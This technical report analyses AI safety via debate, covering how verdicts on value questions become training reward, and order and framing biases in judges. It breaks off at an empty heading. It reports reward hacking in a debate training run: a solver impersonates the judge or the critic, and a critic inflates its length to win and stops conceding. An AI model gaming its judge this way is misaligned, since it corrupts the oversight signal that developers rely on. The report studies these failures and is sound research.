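# Order-invariant training targets for AI debate on value questions

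## How a judge's verdict on a value question becomes a training signal

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people find hard to check. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's choice of winner becomes the reward that trains them. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which side has the stronger argument, because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

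The judge's choice can depend on which side came first or the wording of the question, as well as on the arguments. An order-invariant training target is a rule for turning verdicts into reward that removes the effect of order, and similar rules deal with wording. The problem is worst for value questions, those about what is good, right or worth choosing, because there is no agreed answer key to show which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong.

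### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passport services beforehand, only to follow the exchange. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, so the debate serves mainly to produce a reward.

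The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated this as an empirical claim and ran a small first test. Two programs, one honest and one lying, debated which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time on pixels from the debate. The researchers were more guarded about moral questions, doubting that argument would always move people away from initially wrong moral sentiments.

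### From votes to reward: a 2026 training run

Most later experiments had finished models argue and measured how well the judge did, without training the debaters on the result. In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported a full training run, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe in enough detail to follow a verdict all the way into the reward. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback: a model produces outputs, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.)

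One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both debaters under different prompts. As the solver, it reasons privately about a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution that the critic and the judge can see. As the critic, it reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is never updated during training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, in that order, and names the solver the winner if the final answer is correct and the critic if it is not.

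A single vote from a language model is partly chance, so the software samples the judge eight times on the same transcript. The solver's reward r is the fraction of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes go to the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each would make it the zero-sum game of 2018 without changing what either side should do. The software also subtracts penalties from these rewards for overlong critiques and badly formatted answers. Roughly half of each batch trains the model as solver, and the other half trains it as critic.

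Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the solver faced the judge with no critic. In the baseline, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This is reward hacking, the exploitation of systematic errors in whatever produces the reward. Among other things, the solver learned to write remarks in which it impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. With a critic present, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain over the baseline was small, about two percentage points. The team puts more weight on accuracy holding up after its peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot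 tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost all problems. Limits of between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left the critic no room to explain a subtle error. Instructions were much less effective. The standard prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but the reward of 1 − r encouraged it to object, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues now think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The main lesson for this report is that a mild, seemingly harmless habit in a judge can become a winning strategy for the players once the verdict is the reward.

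### What a value question takes away

Except for the reward curves and the counts of who won, the findings above depend on an answer key. The team chose mathematics so that it could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers without using those answers in training. Other recent work also relies on questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explicitly treats the verdict as a reward label and audits it on programming and logic puzzles, but leaves open whether the results carry over to domains that no program can check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on pairs of scientific and technological claims, exactly one of which was true.

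But the need is greater on less crisp tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a summary of the DeepMind run, that even a coding agent should write code that is maintainable as well as passing its tests, and that maintainability has no automatic check. Value questions are even less clear-cut than maintainability.

Suppose two debaters, Ban and Keep, argue over whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. Part of their dispute is factual, including what happened to air quality and shop takings in cities that tried a ban, and how many residents have no other way of getting around. Debate may well help with that part. But even if the debaters agreed on every such fact, the judge would still have to weigh quieter streets against the trouble caused to a plumber with a van or someone who cannot walk far. Neither debater needs to lie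 about this tradeoff, so the supposed advantage of honesty over lying gives the judge little help.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of debate, suggests that the right answer to a value question might be the one a person would give after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. The essay concedes that it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for real people, and in any case no developer has a set of such answers to check a reward against.

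On value questions, researchers can measure how often each debater wins. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, and reported win rates because they could not compute the judge's accuracy. A win rate measures how persuasive a debater is to a particular judge. If Ban started winning more often during training, its arguments might have improved, or it might have learned to exploit a bias in this judge, like a preference for longer arguments. The reward curve would look the same in both cases.

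Some faults in a judge can be detected without an answer key. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. In most of these debates, one side's speeches had extra padding, jargon, fallacies or an early anchoring claim, and these devices moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The debates were not a neutral sample, since the team kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge. The team estimated the effect by comparing how often people chose a side when it had the manipulated speeches with how often they chose it when its opponent had them. This comparison doesn't require knowing the culprit. The stories did have known culprits, but that information is needed only to count how many verdicts became wrong as a result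 of the manipulation.

Dependence on speech order is also a fault, and anyone can test for it by showing a judge the same speeches in both orders and seeing whether the verdict changes. This test works as well for a value question like the car ban as for a factual one like a whodunit. Much of the appeal of order invariance as a training target is that developers can test for it even when they can't check whether a verdict is correct.

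### How order gets into the reward

Suppose Ban and Keep debate simultaneously, so that in each round neither sees what the other is writing. The finished speeches then make sense in either presentation order, which is the order in which the judge reads them. Speaking order, which is the order in which the debaters produce their speeches, matters when the second speaker can answer the first. In the mathematics run, for example, a critique cannot sensibly come before the solution it criticises. The developers sample the judge eight times with Ban first and eight times with Keep first. The numbers below are invented, and they represent the judge's settled tendency rather than chance variation.

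| Presentation order | Votes for Ban | Ban's reward | Keep's reward | Majority verdict by side | Majority verdict by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban first | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Ban | First |
| Keep first | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.625 | Keep | First |

Ban's reward halves between the two rows, although the wording of both cases is identical. The order gap is the probability that a side wins when heard first minus the probability that it wins when heard second. It is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375 for Ban and 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375 for Keep. The two gaps must be equal under a constant-sum reward, because whatever one side gains by moving from second to first, the other loses by moving from first to second.

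Sampling the judge more often does not remove the effect of order. Repeated votes average out the randomness in how a model answers one fixed transcript, but all eight votes in each row come from reading it in the same order. Eight hundred votes would only make the 0.75 and the 0.375 more precise. Another option is to tell the judge to disregard order, as the judge's prompt does in the three-turn version of the DeepMind protocol. But the judge's compliance would need to be measured, and, as with the honest-broker prompt, an instruction to the debaters may have little effect once they are rewarded for doing otherwise.

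The damage depends on how the developers assign the order. If they draw it at random for each debate, the same speech can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and the debaters learn more slowly from the noisier signal. A fixed rule is worse because it can favour the same side every time. If the case for change always comes first, as it might at a council meeting, Ban gets the bonus in every debate, and so does whichever side favours change on every other question in the training set. The bonus can also affect debates that no human judges. Because human judging is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using it to settle most debates. A predictor trained only on debates in which the case for change came first would learn the advantage of speaking first as part of the strength of that case.

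### The condition on the target

A training target is the quantity computed from verdicts that training pushes the debaters to maximise, or pushes a model of the judge to predict. Write J(q, o) for the value that a target gives to one named side, here Ban, on question q when the judge reads the speeches in order o. The target is order-invariant if

J(q, order 1) = J(q, order 2)

for every question q, with the speeches themselves held fixed. The raw vote share fails on the car ban, since 0.75 is not 0.375.

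It matters that J refers to a side, because votes recorded by position can hide a bias toward the first speaker. The last column of the table records the same votes by position, and the judge looks consistent there because the first speaker wins both times. A judge who ignored the arguments and always voted for the first speaker would be perfectly consistent by position, but the side that judge votes for would change on every question when the speaking order is swapped.

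The same condition applies to frames, which are different wordings of a question that leave the options unchanged. "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?" and "Should the city make its centre free of private cars?" describe the same policy, so a frame-invariant target should give Ban the same value under both wordings.

Theoretical work on debate mostly assumes that the judge's verdict does not depend on the speaking order. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) represents human judgment as an oracle that returns one fixed bit, yes or no, for each question. A judge whose verdict on the car ban changes with the order does not fit this model. One could restore the formalism by counting the order as part of the question, but then the oracle would be answering "should the city ban cars, given that Ban spoke first?" instead of "should the city ban cars?"

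The equation is still a weak requirement. A target that gave each side 0.5 on every question would satisfy it but provide no training signal. A judge who always voted for the longer speech would also satisfy it, because swapping the speeches doesn't change their lengths. A test of order invariance could therefore miss a bias toward length like the one the DeepMind critic exploited.

Researchers can use one of three training targets instead of the raw vote share. The averaged verdict is the mean verdict over a stated set of orders and frames, and each debater receives its side's mean as reward. A stable verdict is the same under every order and frame tested, and questions without one contribute no reward. A reconciled verdict is the one a judge gives after seeing that their verdict changed when only the order or frame did, and trying to resolve the conflict. Averaged and stable verdicts are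 order-invariant by construction if both orders are included. A reconciled verdict is not guaranteed to be order-invariant, because the judge also has to read the two conflicting verdicts in some order.

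## What can be reordered or reworded in a debate, and how far verdicts move

To check whether a target gives Ban the same value in both orders, the developers need a second version of the debate that differs only in order. In some formats they can make one by rearranging the text. In others they have to hold a new debate with new speeches, which makes a changed verdict much harder to interpret.

### Four ways to change a debate

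Re-presenting a debate means showing the judge the same finished speeches in a different order. This works for a simultaneous debate, but only within a round, because Ban's second speech may answer Keep's first and so has to come later. Either side can go first in each round, so a three-round debate has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 transcripts that make sense. The usual practice is to compare only two of them, one with Keep first in every round and one with Ban first. Since the words are the same, a systematic difference between the verdicts can only come from the judge.

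The speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped this way, because later speeches reply to earlier ones. Suppose Ban opens with air-quality figures and Keep replies that the figures come from an unusually windy year. If the judge reads the reply first, it answers a claim that nobody has made yet. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, when they compared sequential and simultaneous debate. They re-ran each sequential debate with the other model opening. Both transcripts make sense, but they contain different speeches, because Keep now has to build a case instead of rebutting one. If Keep does worse, the judge may favour second speakers, or Keep may have argued less well.

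Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, make the same distinction between reordering finished viewpoints and changing who speaks when. They note that a re-run measures the total effect of speaking order, including changes in what later speakers write because of what they have read. Developers might want to remove the part of that effect that comes from the judge and keep the rest, since a better argument ought to win. A re-run alone can't measure the two parts separately.

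Google DeepMind's mathematics run allows neither change, because the critic needs a solution to criticise. In the car ban debate, the developers could at least exchange the roles, so that Ban proposes a plan for Keep to criticise, and then Keep proposes one for Ban to criticise. But the two debates wouldn't be mirror images, because Ban would have to defend a whole plan in the first and find only one serious flaw in the second.

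Relabelling means swapping names such as "Side A" and "Side B" without moving any speech. Almost any format allows this, even a sequential one. The software must also change the names inside the speeches, in case Keep has written "Side A ignores the cost", and translate the verdict back afterwards. In practice, names and positions often go together. On a screen that Carro and colleagues showed their human judges in 2026, Debater 1 came first and argued for Statement 1. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, Side A always opened. In such designs, a judge who prefers the letter A, or whichever option the question lists first, would look like a judge who favours the first speaker. None of the experiments below swapped labels alone, so their order effects may be partly label effects.

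Developers can also reword the question. They can change only the wording the judge sees and keep the speeches, provided the speeches don't quote the old wording, or they can reword the question at the start and hold a new debate. Both are possible in any format. Unlike swapping two speeches, rewording requires developers to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, which is hard. For example, "Should the city stop residents from driving to their own front doors?" describes something that a car ban would do. Keep would call the wording accurate and Ban would call it loaded, and their disagreement about it is part of their disagreement about the ban.

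Carro and colleagues provide a rough idea of how often rewording a question changes a model's stance. Before holding any debates, they put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and took each model's most common answer over five attempts. They then paraphrased the scenarios and asked again. They dropped the 155 questions, just over half, on which at least one model changed its stance, leaving 145. The rate for a single model was probably much lower. If the models changed independently and equally often, each would have to change on about 17% of questions to produce this total.

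Chance variation probably explains little of this. When the researchers repeated identical prompts, each model's answers had an average entropy (a measure of how much they vary) between 0.011 and 0.021, where the maximum is about 1.10. But the models were answering alone, and a judge who has just read a debate might be more or less sensitive to wording. The filter also matters for the results on speaking order, because it kept the questions on which four models' answers stayed the same after a paraphrase. Those questions may be unusually clear-cut, and order could well matter more on the ones the researchers dropped.

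### Measurements on value questions

On the remaining 145 questions, the four models debated in all six pairings, with three speeches a side of about 200 words each. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fifth model, judged the debates. Each pairing held 290 sequential debates, two per question, with a different model opening each time. If position made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Winning 162 debates, or 56%, would be just enough for significance. If each side of the question had opened equally often, that would mean an order gap of 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12. Carro and colleagues describe the five results as highly significant, so the second speaker's share in those pairings was probably larger than 56%.

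However, one side may have opened more often than the other. The opening model chose which side to defend, and its opponent got the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of a judge whose personality the researchers had designed to clash with the stance the opener gave when asked directly. Openers often picked the side that would please this imaginary judge. The real judge had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. If its leanings resembled those of the debaters, which seems plausible, the second speaker often ended up with the side the judge already preferred. Letting each model open once doesn't fix this, because when both models choose the same side as openers, the second speaker defends the other side both times.

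Some of the second speaker's advantage may therefore come from the side it was defending. Speaking last could still help, since the opponent can't reply, but this experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

The judge usually chose the same side when a question was debated repeatedly. On average, 85.9% of the 12 verdicts on a question matched the majority in sequential debate, and 84.5% of the 24 verdicts did in simultaneous debate. The simultaneous figure gives an upper bound on how often changing the order of the speeches changed the verdict. The 24 verdicts came from 12 debates, each judged in both orders, and on average 15.5% of them, or about 3.7, went against the majority. Each debate whose verdict reversed between orders includes one of these minority verdicts, so on average at most 3.7 of the 12 debates, or 31%, can have reversed.

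The true share was probably lower, because the debaters and their speeches also varied across the 12 debates. Even so, the judge did not give the same verdict all 24 times on any of the 145 questions. Carro and colleagues suspect that the high agreement reflects the judge's own prior leanings. If so, the agreement would be a poor sign of careful judging, since a judge who ignored the debate would have no order gap.

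Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied debates in which the models give the verdicts themselves, with no separate judge. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The models had up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame. In simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3.1% of dilemmas when facing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on 0.6% when facing Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28% to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 looked much less firm, as both it and Gemini tended to go along with verdicts they had already seen. The speaking order strongly affected their verdicts.

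The statistical model in the study makes it clear where speaking order comes in. Each possible verdict v has a score, and a higher score makes v more likely:

score of v = baseline + α · (1 if the model chose v last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ · (times others chose v in earlier rounds) + γ₂ · (times others have already chose v in this round)

The baseline combines the model's general preference for v with how well v fits the dilemma. α measures inertia, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity. In a simultaneous debate the last term is always zero, because no model has seen another's verdict from the current round. In a sequential debate it is zero for the first speaker but can be nonzero for later ones. If γ₂ were 1, each earlier speaker who chose v would multiply the odds of v against any other verdict by about 2.7. A model can have both high inertia and high conformity, in which case it adopts its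 first verdict from earlier speakers and then keeps it. This would fit GPT-4.1's behaviour in both formats.

Speaking order can also change what the debaters write. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had three agents play a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party, and tried all six speaking orders. Another model scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a proposition about the topic. Order significantly affected the average scores on three of the four topics (abortion, climate change and gun violence). All the agents leaned further right in the opening statements and first rounds when the Republican opened, and further left when the Democrat did. The differences had largely disappeared by the closing remarks, after ten rounds.

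These scores describe the speeches, and no judge picked a winner. The agents could also change their positions, whereas debaters in AI safety experiments usually have to defend a fixed side. But a judge reads the early rounds as well as the closing remarks, so a re-run can give the judge different material even when the debaters end with similar positions.

### Measurements where the answer is known

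The clearest measurements of the effect of re-presenting a debate come from factual questions. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 hold simultaneous debates over 100 pairs of scientific and technological claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Each judge read every debate twice, once with the advocate of the true claim first and once with that advocate second. Three of the judges were small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In some conditions, the judge's instructions also included a general belief about the topic, either correct or wrong.

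| Judge | Belief supplied | Correct, true side first | Correct, true side second | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 83.3% | 42.4% | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Correct | 94.8% | 29.3% | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 86.5% | 53.5% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 89.6% | 58.6% | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct | 90.9% | 96.0% | −0.05 |

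Accuracy here is the true side's win rate, so the difference between the two accuracy columns is the order gap. These numbers may not hold for value questions.

For the small models, the speaking order determined whether debate helped. Gemma, when given a correct belief, was right 77.0% of the time before reading the debate. Its accuracy rose to 94.8% when the true side came first and fell to 29.3%, well below chance, when the true side came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect, though it leaned slightly towards the second speaker. It also followed the supplied belief closely. When that belief was wrong, it chose correctly only 7.1% of the time in one order and 9.1% in the other. This left little room for the order to matter, so the result is weak evidence that order would not affect Claude on a question where it was undecided.

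The main figures for human judges come from the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who judged debates without any manipulated speeches, the difference was larger, 75% against 32%. The researchers say they balanced the speaking order so that position had no connection with which side was right. The correct side opened in two of the four stories and spoke second in the other two, but within any one story the same side always opened. The 63% therefore comes entirely from the stories about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, and the 41% from those about a missing briefcase and a missing trophy.

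Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the team analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. An effect of order could produce this pattern, but the trophy and the briefcase may also just have been harder cases. The team's p-value of less than 0.001 treats the 369 judges as independent tests of order, but order varied only between the four stories. There are six ways to choose two stories out of four, so even if order had no effect, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two easiest stories were the ones in which the culprit's accuser opened.

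Some evidence from the same experiment favours an effect of order. Six language models also judged the debates. On the four unmanipulated debates, the models chose the first speaker in 9 of their 24 verdicts, while 70.8% of the human judges did. The models were also right more often about the briefcase and the trophy (8 of 12 verdicts) than about the quarterback and the necklace (5 of 12). So the first speakers' speeches weren't obviously stronger, and the cases that people found hard weren't hard for everyone. This makes a human preference for the first speaker more likely, though people and models may find different clues convincing, and the models may have position biases of their own.

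A better test would have taken little extra work. The model that generated the speeches wrote each side's main argument independently and wrote the rebuttals in reply to a preset claim instead of the opponent's actual wording, so the team could probably have shown half of the judges of each story the same speeches in the opposite order.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same questions in both speaking orders. Their teams consisted of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in turn for four rounds on 798 multiple-choice questions with known answers, and a majority vote settled the team's answer. The researchers measured the strong model's influence by counting how often the team adopted its answer on questions where the strong and weak models had disagreed when answering alone. Across ten combinations of models, when the strong model spoke last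 instead of first, it had much less influence and the teams were less accurate.

These models were trying to reach an answer together, so the result may not apply to an outside judge who watches two advocates. Xu and colleagues also mention a 2026 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues changed the order of independently written viewpoints in the text that debating models read before updating their answers. The later viewpoints had more influence. Speaking first and appearing first on the page can therefore have opposite effects, even in broadly similar tasks.

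### Why a fixed correction fails

Carro and colleagues compare their two sets of results and conclude that position bias depends on both the format and the judge. Judges favoured the second speaker in the sequential debates of 2025, while the small judges of 2026 favoured the first. A handicap subtracted from one speaker's reward to correct for the bias in one experiment would therefore penalise the wrong speaker in the other. None of these experiments provides a handicap for human judges on value questions.

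Measuring the bias separately for each judge wouldn't be enough either, because the same judge's bias can vary with its instructions. When Gemma's instructions supplied a correct belief, moving the true side from first to second lowered its accuracy from 71.6% to 19.8%, a drop of 52 percentage points. When the supplied belief was wrong, accuracy fell from 27.1% to 7.0%, a drop of 20 points. The second drop is smaller partly because accuracy that starts at 27.1% has less room to fall. In log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, the drops are closer, at about 2.3 and 1.6, but still not equal.

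A handicap that works for the car ban could fail on another question. Ban wins 0.75 of the votes when heard first and 0.375 when heard second. Taking 0.1875 from whichever side comes first and giving it to the other would bring Ban to 0.5625 in both orders. But suppose the same judge has a gap of only 0.05 between the two orders on a question about school uniforms. The same handicap would turn that gap into −0.325, giving the second speaker a large advantage it didn't have before. To avoid this, the developers have to measure the effect of order on each question by having the judge decide that question in both orders.

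## Averaging verdicts over orders and frames

Once the judge has decided the car ban in both orders, the developers have two numbers for Ban and need a single reward, and the simplest solution is to take the mean. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), in which models picked the morally worse of two situations, describes collecting verdicts in both orders as standard practice in research on the moral views of language models.

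### The averaged verdict

Write p₁ for the probability that the judge picks Ban when Ban's speeches come first, and p₂ for the probability when they come second. Ban's averaged verdict is

m = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

For the car ban this gives (0.75 + 0.375) / 2 = 0.5625. Keep gets (0.25 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.4375, so the two rewards still add up to 1. The number has a plain meaning: it is Ban's chance of winning if a coin toss decides who comes first. (For the same reason, one judgment in a random order is an unbiased but noisy estimate of it.)

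Averaging has the same effect as a handicap set to half of each question's order gap. On the school uniform question, it moves only 0.025 from the first side to the second, so it avoids the overcorrection of a fixed handicap.

The same idea extends to any stated list of orders and frames. Each combination of an order o and a frame f gets a weight w(o, f), and the weights add up to 1:

m = sum over the list of w(o, f) × p(o, f)

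With two orders and two frames, the judge decides the question four times, and each verdict has a weight of one quarter. Leaving out some combinations can mix the effects of order and frame. If Ban came first only under the wording that suited it, nobody could tell how much of its advantage came from the wording and how much from going first.

The developers could also average over more than two of the eight transcripts of a three-round debate. The closest evidence on whether more orders help comes from a different task. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six language models score texts by choosing from a list of score descriptions, and varied the order of the list. In 8 of 12 tests, averaging over ten different orders agreed better with human ratings than ten readings in one fixed order. Judges with a strong position bias gained most clearly. For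 the judges that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit and five gave about 85%. If debates behave similarly, a few of the eight transcripts would give most of the benefit, and averaging would do little for a judge with a weak order bias.

### Splitting two verdicts into preference and position

An averaged verdict of 0.5625 could also come from a judge who gave Ban 0.5625 in both orders. The developers can distinguish that judge from the one in the example by splitting the two verdicts into a part that depends on the side and a part that depends on the position.

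Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, use a simple version of this split. Score each verdict by how strongly it favours whoever comes first. In the forward order that is Ban, and in the reversed order it is Keep. If q is the judge's preference for Ban and b is the bonus for coming first, then

forward = q + b

reversed = −q + b

The sign of q changes because the reversed score measures support for Keep. Subtracting one equation from the other gives q, and adding them gives b:

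q = (forward − reversed) / 2

b = (forward + reversed) / 2

For the car ban, the score is the first speaker's probability of winning minus one half. It is 0.25 in the forward order and 0.125 in the reversed order, so q = 0.0625 and b = 0.1875. The averaged verdict is one half plus q, and the order gap is twice b.

The arithmetic works for any two numbers, but calling q a preference assumes that the two parts are additive, meaning that coming first is worth the same b to either side, however strongly the judge prefers one of them. This can't be exactly true of probabilities, because a judge who gives Ban 0.95 when it comes second can't add another 0.375 when it comes first. Gondara and colleagues used a five-step scale from −2 ("much worse") to +2 ("much better") and warn of similar distortion near its ends. Their version also assumes that the steps are evenly spaced.

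Three language models compared 500 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions in both orders. The position bonus b was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second answer, and +0.89 for a Nemotron model, which favoured the first. The models also compared an answer with an identical copy of itself. Because the copies are identical, q must be zero, and any verdict other than a tie is purely a position effect. Nemotron's average score was 0.92 in favour of the first copy, close to its b of +0.89.

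The other two models fit the additive assumption less well. DeepSeek returned a tie on 95.8% of the identical pairs and Qwen on 99.6%, so the average position effect on these pairs was at most about 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.01 for Qwen. If position added a fixed bonus to every comparison, the bonus should have appeared here too, even if the models detected that the answers were the same.

### When order helps both sides equally

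Statisticians often assume that effects add in log-odds instead, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means an even chance and positive values mean a verdict for Ban is more likely than not. Suppose the judge's preference for Ban is q = 1, a probability of 0.73, and coming first adds b = 2 to either side's log-odds.

| Case | Log-odds for Ban | Probability that Ban wins |
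|---|---|---|
| Ban first | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Ban second | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the two probabilities | | 0.61 |
| No position effect | 1 | 0.73 |

Averaging gives the right winner, but it shrinks Ban's margin above 50% from 23 percentage points to 11. Ban was already likely to win, so coming first could raise its probability by only 22 points, while coming second lowered it by 46.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, prove that this always happens when the position effect is symmetric in log-odds. The average keeps the winner but moves the probability towards one half, unless the position effect is zero or the sides were exactly level to begin with. If p is the probability without a position effect, then

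m − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

where u = tanh(q/2) and t = tanh(b/2). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Here t has a direct interpretation: when two sides are equally good, it is the probability that the judge picks the first minus the probability that the judge picks the second. In the example t is 0.76 and u is 0.46, so the last factor is 0.48, and Ban keeps slightly less than half of its lead.

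When the sides are nearly level, the factor is close to 1 − t². A judge who picks the first of two equally good sides 90% of the time has t = 0.8, so a small lead shrinks to 36% of its original size. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived this approximation and tested it on language models that compared other models' responses. It estimated each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly the judge's verdicts respond to a difference in quality. Across 15 judges, averaging the two orders kept a median of 93% of the sensitivity estimated by modelling position explicitly. For Llama-4-Scout, which had a strong position bias, the figure was only 54%.

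The shrinkage makes different situations look alike. A judge with a mild preference for Ban (q = 0.45) and no order effect would also produce an averaged verdict of 0.61. The debaters would get the same rewards in both cases, and a model trained to predict averaged verdicts would learn to treat the two questions as equally close. Questions with large order effects also produce a narrower range of rewards, so they have less influence on training. That may be desirable if a large order effect means the judge has no firm view, but the judge in this example has a fairly clear view and is also easily swayed by order.

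### When order helps one side more than the other

Now suppose Ban's case begins with a vivid description of children playing in a quiet street, which affects how the judge reads everything after it. Keep's case is a list of practical objections that is about equally persuasive first or second. If order had no effect, the judge would slightly prefer Keep, with log-odds for Ban of q = −0.5, or a probability of 0.38. Putting Ban's case first adds 3 to its log-odds, and putting it second subtracts only 1.

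Ban's log-odds are then 2.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second. The corresponding probabilities are 0.92 and 0.18. Their mean is 0.55, so Ban wins although the judge would otherwise have preferred Keep. Averaging the log-odds doesn't help either, because their mean is 0.5, which gives Ban a probability of 0.62.

The developers couldn't discover this from the verdicts. They see two numbers, but there are three unknowns:

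q + gain from coming first = 2.5

q − loss from coming second = −1.5

Every value of q has a gain and a loss that fit, including these:

| Preference for Ban, q | Gain when first | Loss when second | Winner without order effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Ban |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | Ban |

More votes would measure 2.5 and −1.5 more precisely but wouldn't help choose between the rows. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that two orders are enough to separate preference from position if the judge's only bias is a position effect of equal size in both orders. Only the middle row of the table fits that assumption. The paper also shows that one order is not enough, even under this assumption.

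A related result explains why the problem is so hard to fix. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, consider a judge that gives elaborate answers a bonus on top of their quality. If every elaborate answer were better by some amount and the bonus were smaller by the same amount, the judge's verdicts would not change. Comparisons therefore reveal only the sum of quality and bonus. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every value of the bonus fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

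Ban's special advantage behaves like that bonus. Its gain of 3 and loss of 1 are an ordinary position effect of 2, which changes sign when the speeches swap places, plus an extra 1 that favors Ban in both orders. Swapping the speeches reveals the position effect but can't separate the extra 1 from a real preference for Ban.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that they could measure the bonus by showing the same content in plain and elaborate versions, which changes the bonus while the quality stays fixed. The developers could similarly show Ban's case with and without the street scene. But they would first have to decide whether the scene is a presentational trick or part of the argument, since quiet streets are one of the reasons for a ban.

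"The preference without order" is therefore partly a convention. A judge has to read one of the two speeches first, so there is no order-free verdict to check the assumption against. The averaged verdict doesn't depend on this convention as long as we read it only as the win rate when a coin decides the order. Ban would win 55% of the time under that procedure, whichever row of the table is true.

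### Choosing and weighting the frames

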